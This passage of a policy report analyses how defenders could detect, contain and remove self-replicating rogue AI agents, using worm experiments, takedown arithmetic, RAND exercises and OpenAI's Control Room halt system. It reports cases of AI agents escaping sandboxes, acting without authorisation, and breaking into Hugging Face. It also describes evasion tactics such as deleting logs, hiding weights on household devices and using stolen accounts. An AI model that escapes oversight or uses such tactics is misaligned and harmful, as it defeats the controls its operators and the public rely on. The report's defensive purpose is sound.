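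These findings are more reassuring than the 2024 analysis, but they do not refute it. An AI company controls the machines its agents run on and can investigate them, while no single organisation can do this for agents spread across the internet. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusions may not hold for newer agents. Participation was voluntary, and a company could have withdrawn without public notice.

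### What network owners can do

If no supplier can act, defence depends on the people who run each network. Guan and colleagues propose better detection, finding and patching weaknesses in advance, and network isolation. Their experiment included none of these defences, so it offers only indirect evidence for them.

Their worm would have been fairly easy to detect because its copies called back over unusual network ports, added login keys to the machines they took over, and tried the same passwords on many machines. But a criminal's version could use the administrator rights it gained to hide, by deleting logs or imitating normal traffic.

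An incident in July 2026 suggests that monitoring outgoing traffic can catch an agent. AISI was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems through Tor. The AI system had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, including potentially harmful activity directed at real people, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). The activity reached outsiders even though AISI had expert staff and was deliberately testing these abilities, so an ordinary company would probably do worse.

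Owners could also use AI, perhaps an adapted version of the worm, to search for weaknesses before an attacker does. The experiment gives some reason for optimism, because the worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%, and a defender needs only to identify the weakness and repair it. The worm made hundreds of queries to its model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network as a result, so owners would also have some time to act.

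Five days would still be too short for many organisations, judging by how many Windows machines lacked the Conficker patch after more than two months. Guan and colleagues expect the available time to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

Isolation limits the number of machines a copy can reach. A "zero-trust" network checks that every request is authorised, even if it comes from inside the network. Micro-segmentation divides a network into small zones with barriers between them. Guan's test network had no such barriers, and every machine could reach every other.

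The worm gained control in 44% of attempts and installed a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. As a rough estimate, if each copy could reach only two uninfected machines and attack each once, it would produce 0.77 new copies on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Repeated attempts would raise that number, so someone would still have to find and remove the copies. The team plans to publish its test network, which would let other researchers measure how well these defences work.

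### Would identity checks stop an agent?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks, known in banking as "know your customer" checks, at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites. An agent that could not pass them would find it harder to rent processors, move money or hire people.

A simple identity check stopped every model in AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025. To pass, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card, and some tried to draw the card from scratch with basic image software. But the models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, so weaker checks would probably not have stopped them.

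That failure may no longer reflect what models can do. AISI expected a substantial improvement because better image generators had appeared since its tests. By summer 2025, the strongest models in AISI's replication tests did better at obtaining computing power and money than at anything else tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

An agent could also avoid the identity check by using the account of the person who launched it, as in the OpenClaw example, or a stolen account that has already passed. Infostealers make stolen logins plentiful. Identity records would still help investigators connect accounts opened with the same document or trace the person behind an agent.

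A rule that applied only to large orders would miss agents like those in the experiments, which could run on a single GPU. *Small models, big threats* (2026) similarly argues that rules based on computing power can limit how far an attacker scales up but leave the public exposed to attacks that need little computing. Checking every small rental would burden many honest customers, and an agent would need only one provider that did not check. The case for checks is strongest for customers who rent many GPUs, because checking them would make it harder for a rogue population to grow large.

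### Shared blocklists

Companies that find an agent could share what they know about it, much as the Conficker coalition shared lists of domain names. The evidence for this comes from botnets and transfers poorly to agents, because defenders could compute Conficker's future domain names but could list only the accounts, payment addresses and servers that an agent had already used. That list would always be somewhat out of date, and in Palisade's chain a new copy appeared about every 54 minutes.

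Stolen access keys are good candidates for a coalition's blocklist because cancelling one affects only an account that is already compromised. Digital fingerprints of a hostile agent's tools would work until the agent rewrote them. A fingerprint of its model would be a poor choice because many legitimate users run the same open weights. Server addresses change hands, so an old entry could block an innocent customer.

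In the Citadel case, Microsoft seized sinkholes that belonged to other researchers, and such lists could contain similar mistakes. Entries should therefore expire automatically, and somebody should be available to hear complaints. Members would also have to keep the list private, since an agent could use a public one to learn which of its copies defenders had found. Some members of the Conficker coalition similarly feared that the worm's author was reading their mailing list.

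### Removing the remaining copies

Cutting off an agent's resources may leave inactive but intact copies. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before removing these copies would force defenders to start over. In his hypothetical example, an agent splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. The program restarts the agent when reports suggest that the restrictions are ending. The agent would need long-term planning and access to a great many devices.

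He also discusses two proposals by Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND. One is an AI agent that would hunt down and remove rogue copies. It would probably need as much freedom as the agent it was hunting, so defenders might have to contain it too. Critics' legal objections to police uninstallers would also apply to it. The other proposal is "digital vermin", programs that would spread rapidly and compete with the rogue agent for computing resources. Vermeer is unsure that they could compete effectively.

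Replacing the affected network and computing equipment would come closest to guaranteeing the hostile agents' removal. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

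## How fast would a coalition have to act, and who could order it?

If defenders remove most of an agent's copies but not all of them, they gain only the time the survivors need to multiply again. A simple model gives an idea of how long that is. Suppose the number of copies doubles every d days and defenders remove a share c of them all at once. The population is back to its old size after

d × log2(1/(1 − c)) days.

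Removing half of the copies sets the agent back by one doubling. Removing 94%, the share of Trickbot's known servers that Microsoft disabled in October 2020, sets it back by about 4.1 doublings, and removing 99% by about 6.6. The last few copies are worth a great deal of effort because going from 94% to 99% removal gains more time than going from nothing to 80%.

The doubling time is much less certain. In Guan's experiment, the worm had put working copies on an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines after a week. If it started from one copy, it doubled every 1.6 days on average. Palisade's chain of servers gained a new copy every 54 minutes, which suggests a far faster pace. The table shows how long the population would take to recover at these speeds and at a slower one.

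| Doubling time | Basis | 94% removed | 99% removed | 99.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | Palisade's chain, if every copy kept making new ones and never failed | 3.7 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| 1.6 days | Average over a week in Guan's network | 6.5 days | 10.7 days | 16 days |
| 7 days | A slower agent, for comparison | 28 days | 47 days | 70 days |

Conficker's opponents took 68 days after the outbreak to set up a mailing list. In that time, an agent that doubled every 1.6 days would double 42 times, growing from one copy to more than four trillion. It would run out of suitable machines long before then, so the assumption of constant doubling is useful only for the early part of an outbreak.

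The doubling time of 1.6 days comes from a laboratory with no defenders, where every machine had a weakness and the copies shared processors that the researchers supplied. Growth was also linear at first, at about three machines a day. An agent that lost 940 of its 1,000 copies would need six and a half days to replace them if it kept doubling at that pace, but 313 days if it could add only three a day. Whether a large population grows faster than a small one therefore matters more than the exact doubling time. A shortage of processors would push growth towards the slower rate, while newer models might speed it up.

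The agent's growth during a delay can cancel out a takedown. If a coalition spent six and a half days agreeing on what to do while the number of copies doubled every 1.6 days, removing 94% of them would leave as many as there were on the first day.

### Removing copies every day

Defenders would do better to keep removing copies than to rely on one large action. If the population doubles every 1.6 days, it grows by about 54% a day, and removing 35% of the copies each day would hold it level. Removing 20% a day would only lengthen the doubling time to 3.3 days. Removing 50% would shrink the population by 23% a day, enough to reduce 1,000 copies to one in about 26 days.

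To keep the number of the agent's copies from growing, defenders would have to find and remove the average copy within 2.3 days. Companies have typically taken much longer to notice an intruder, with a median of ten days in one industry report. If half of the copies survived for ten days, their number would still double every 1.9 days.

Defenders could follow a large action with daily removal. After a 94% takedown, removing 35% a day would hold the agent at 6% of its former size. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled 58 of Trickbot's 59 replacement servers, but Trickbot recovered once the pressure eased. Each repeated takedown has to come before the population recovers. The two actions against StealC were five months apart, which would be too long at any of the speeds in the table.

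The model assumes that defenders can remove the same share of the agent's copies every day. In practice they would find the poorly hidden copies first, and the rest would be harder to find. But the model also ignores that each machine defenders repaired as well as cleaned would leave the agent with fewer places to go.

### An exercise for the US government

Part of the delay would come from governments working out what had happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

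The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

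Participants' advice in the first round depended heavily on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might require the United States to move forces to deter action against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have been damaging.

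If the answer took a week, an agent spreading as fast as Guan's worm would have about 20 times as many copies by then. But the participants identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. Conficker is a precedent for this approach. Its opponents blocked its domain names without knowing who had written it, and an investigation into the author could continue in the meantime.

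Authority was a problem in all four runs. Participants tried to shut down infected or vulnerable machines, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. Private companies, some of them abroad, built and operated most of the equipment, and the government would have depended on network owners even for information about what the agents were doing. Participants did not know which systems they could switch off separately or what harm a shutdown would cause. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into products. Others worried about civil rights and about security, since a switch that stops thousands of machines would itself be a target.

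Participants also said the United States lacked both a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems and the means to carry one out. They wanted secure communications that did not depend on infected networks, backups for services such as finance and health care, and people who could quickly analyse a captured AI model. Much of that expertise is in AI companies, so some participants proposed a standing partnership with them. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the response needed.

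These results are good evidence of what experienced officials believe they lack, but weaker evidence of what an agent could do, because RAND wrote a scenario whose agents were far more powerful than any that researchers have tested. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round, but by then the agents in the scenario were already all over the world.

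### Plans that say who decides

Several researchers have tried to supply the missing plan. Gruetzemacher compares his May 2026 proposal with two plans from 2025. One, by Somani and colleagues at RAND, concentrates on preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties involved. The other, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is a more specific playbook that also sorts incidents into types. Gruetzemacher took up that idea and linked each type to particular measures.

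The plans also differ in which incidents they cover. Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophic loss of control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The other two use broader definitions. A worm on a few dozen company machines would probably fall outside his framework, though responding that early could matter most because there would be few copies to remove.

He says that who decides depends on whether the AI system is working against its operators. If it is, his three classes of containment measures form a ladder, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. A developer might take the mildest measures on its own. Class 1 would need higher-level approval, and Class 2 would need approval from the highest political authority and extremely strong evidence. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

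For accidents, such as trading or control systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave a safe range. An AI circuit breaker would also act at a preset threshold, without waiting for an order, and would be easy to reset. If the breaker itself failed, it should leave the system disconnected. He thinks companies and regulators could install these breakers now with little political difficulty, while the ladder would need new national security procedures.

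This division makes sense for slow incidents but is doubtful for a self-spreading agent, which is an adversary but may move too fast for a ladder. If officials took two days over each of three steps, an agent that doubled every 1.6 days would have 13 times as many copies by the end. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap and would allow automatic measures against an adversary in extreme circumstances. There is a case for allowing them much earlier if they are narrow and reversible, such as suspending one account or isolating one machine. People should still decide on larger shutdowns, because an agent might learn to trigger automatic ones on purpose.

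He also says action would be especially valuable during the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable computers and have no spare copies. If the system survives this window, defenders may face a swarm of copies on cloud servers and household devices, each fairly weak but hard to eradicate together. He leaves detection and verification to others, so his framework does not explain how anyone would know that the window was open.

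### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide, if an AI system threatened humanity or the survival of the government. He concludes that an internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI programs are each unlikely to be reliable.

The first of three ways to attempt an internet shutdown is to attack the protocol that networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large "Tier 1" providers, which form the internet's backbone, withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might detect the change and reverse it automatically.

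The second target, the domain name system, is the more practical option because nine of the twelve organisations that operate its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of those servers around the world, and other computers store records, so most name lookups would continue to work for about a day. An AI system might not need names at all, because it could store numeric addresses and connect to them directly.

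The third way is to disconnect submarine cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, connections within countries and companies' private links would remain.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the agent. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and coordinate this work without the internet. Conficker's opponents worked through mailing lists and shared data, and sinkholes are useless if no traffic reaches them. A shutdown could therefore take away a coalition's tools while leaving copies active inside local networks. It would also disrupt payments, public safety and the control of infrastructure.

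An electromagnetic pulse would do far more physical damage. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, and the pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits. Near its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and many data centres may have similar protection. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

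The number of weapons needed is another obstacle. One explosion produces a field above 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for an attack and respond with their own weapons. The pulses would also destroy power grids that people need to survive, and the AI system might still return from shielded machines or backups. Vermeer thinks that if defenders know where the computers are, cutting power to them would be better.

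His third option is specialised AI programs, the hunting agents and "digital vermin" described earlier. They would be more precise than the other two, but they are still speculative, could escape control themselves and might not defeat a sophisticated opponent.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, which are closer to what botnet takedowns have done. His pessimism about global weapons does not extend to these measures, but it is a good reason to act while an agent is still confined to machines that somebody can identify. His conclusions agree with those of the RAND exercise and Gruetzemacher, but the three are not independent, because Vermeer helped write the exercise report and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper.

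### Halting a model inside one company

AI companies are better placed than governments to act within seconds, at least on their own computers, and an incident at OpenAI shows why they need to prepare to do so. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

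The agent therefore had a route to the internet for about as long as Palisade's agent took to cross three servers. As far as is known, it did not try to copy itself in that time. The delay is still worrying because it came after detection had worked well, at a company that owned the machines and needed nobody's permission to switch them off.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The company now trains these models without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the barriers for gaps. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

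The company has also built a central halt system for its research computers, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. A separate monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

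An order to stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it further, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's services for customers have their own procedures for taking a model offline.

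Control Room closely resembles the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends. It would have shortened the September incident considerably if it had worked as designed, though OpenAI had also expected the earlier automatic stop to work. The 35 seconds do not include the time a person or monitor needs to decide that something is wrong. The system works by withholding output from OpenAI's models, so it could not stop a copy that was running an open-weight model on someone else's computer or had switched to another company's model.

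### Between companies and between states

A halt that extends beyond one company's machines would require other companies to cooperate. A developer that discovered its agent on a rival's cloud service would have to find the right contact, explain the evidence and hope for a quick decision. During the Conficker campaign, ICANN had to waive contractual rules before some registries could help, and it later created a standing procedure for emergencies. AI companies and cloud providers could similarly agree in advance on who may request a suspension, how much evidence they must provide and how long it lasts before review.

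The agreements now being discussed are mostly about developing models safely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should document the risks and safeguards before they continue training an advanced model. The company has since proposed that competing labs adopt common rules and prove that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed limits on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not set the threshold. Such rules might make an escape less likely, but they would not give one company the right to stop an agent on another company's computers.

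Some American politicians have proposed giving the government the power to order a shutdown. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the decision with the companies. Also in September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

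A government order would be quicker than a new lawsuit, and it would not depend on a company's willingness to interrupt its own business. But it would work only if the recipient could carry it out. Stan notes that large models run in many data centres, which companies design so that no single failure stops the service, and that the developer may not control all of them. For copies on hacked computers, American investigators would still need warrants or court orders like those they use against botnets. They could prepare the applications in advance, and judges could let them add newly discovered machines to an existing order, as the Trickbot order did for servers.

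Cooperation between countries is further behind. Participants in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue agents, set up before a crisis so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments negotiate rules for simultaneous shutdowns and for disconnecting networks across borders. Police in many countries work together against botnets, but they usually choose the date after months or years of preparation. In the Sality case, Europol had supported the work for nine years. Against an agent that recovered within days, the same countries would have to act on evidence they had received that week.
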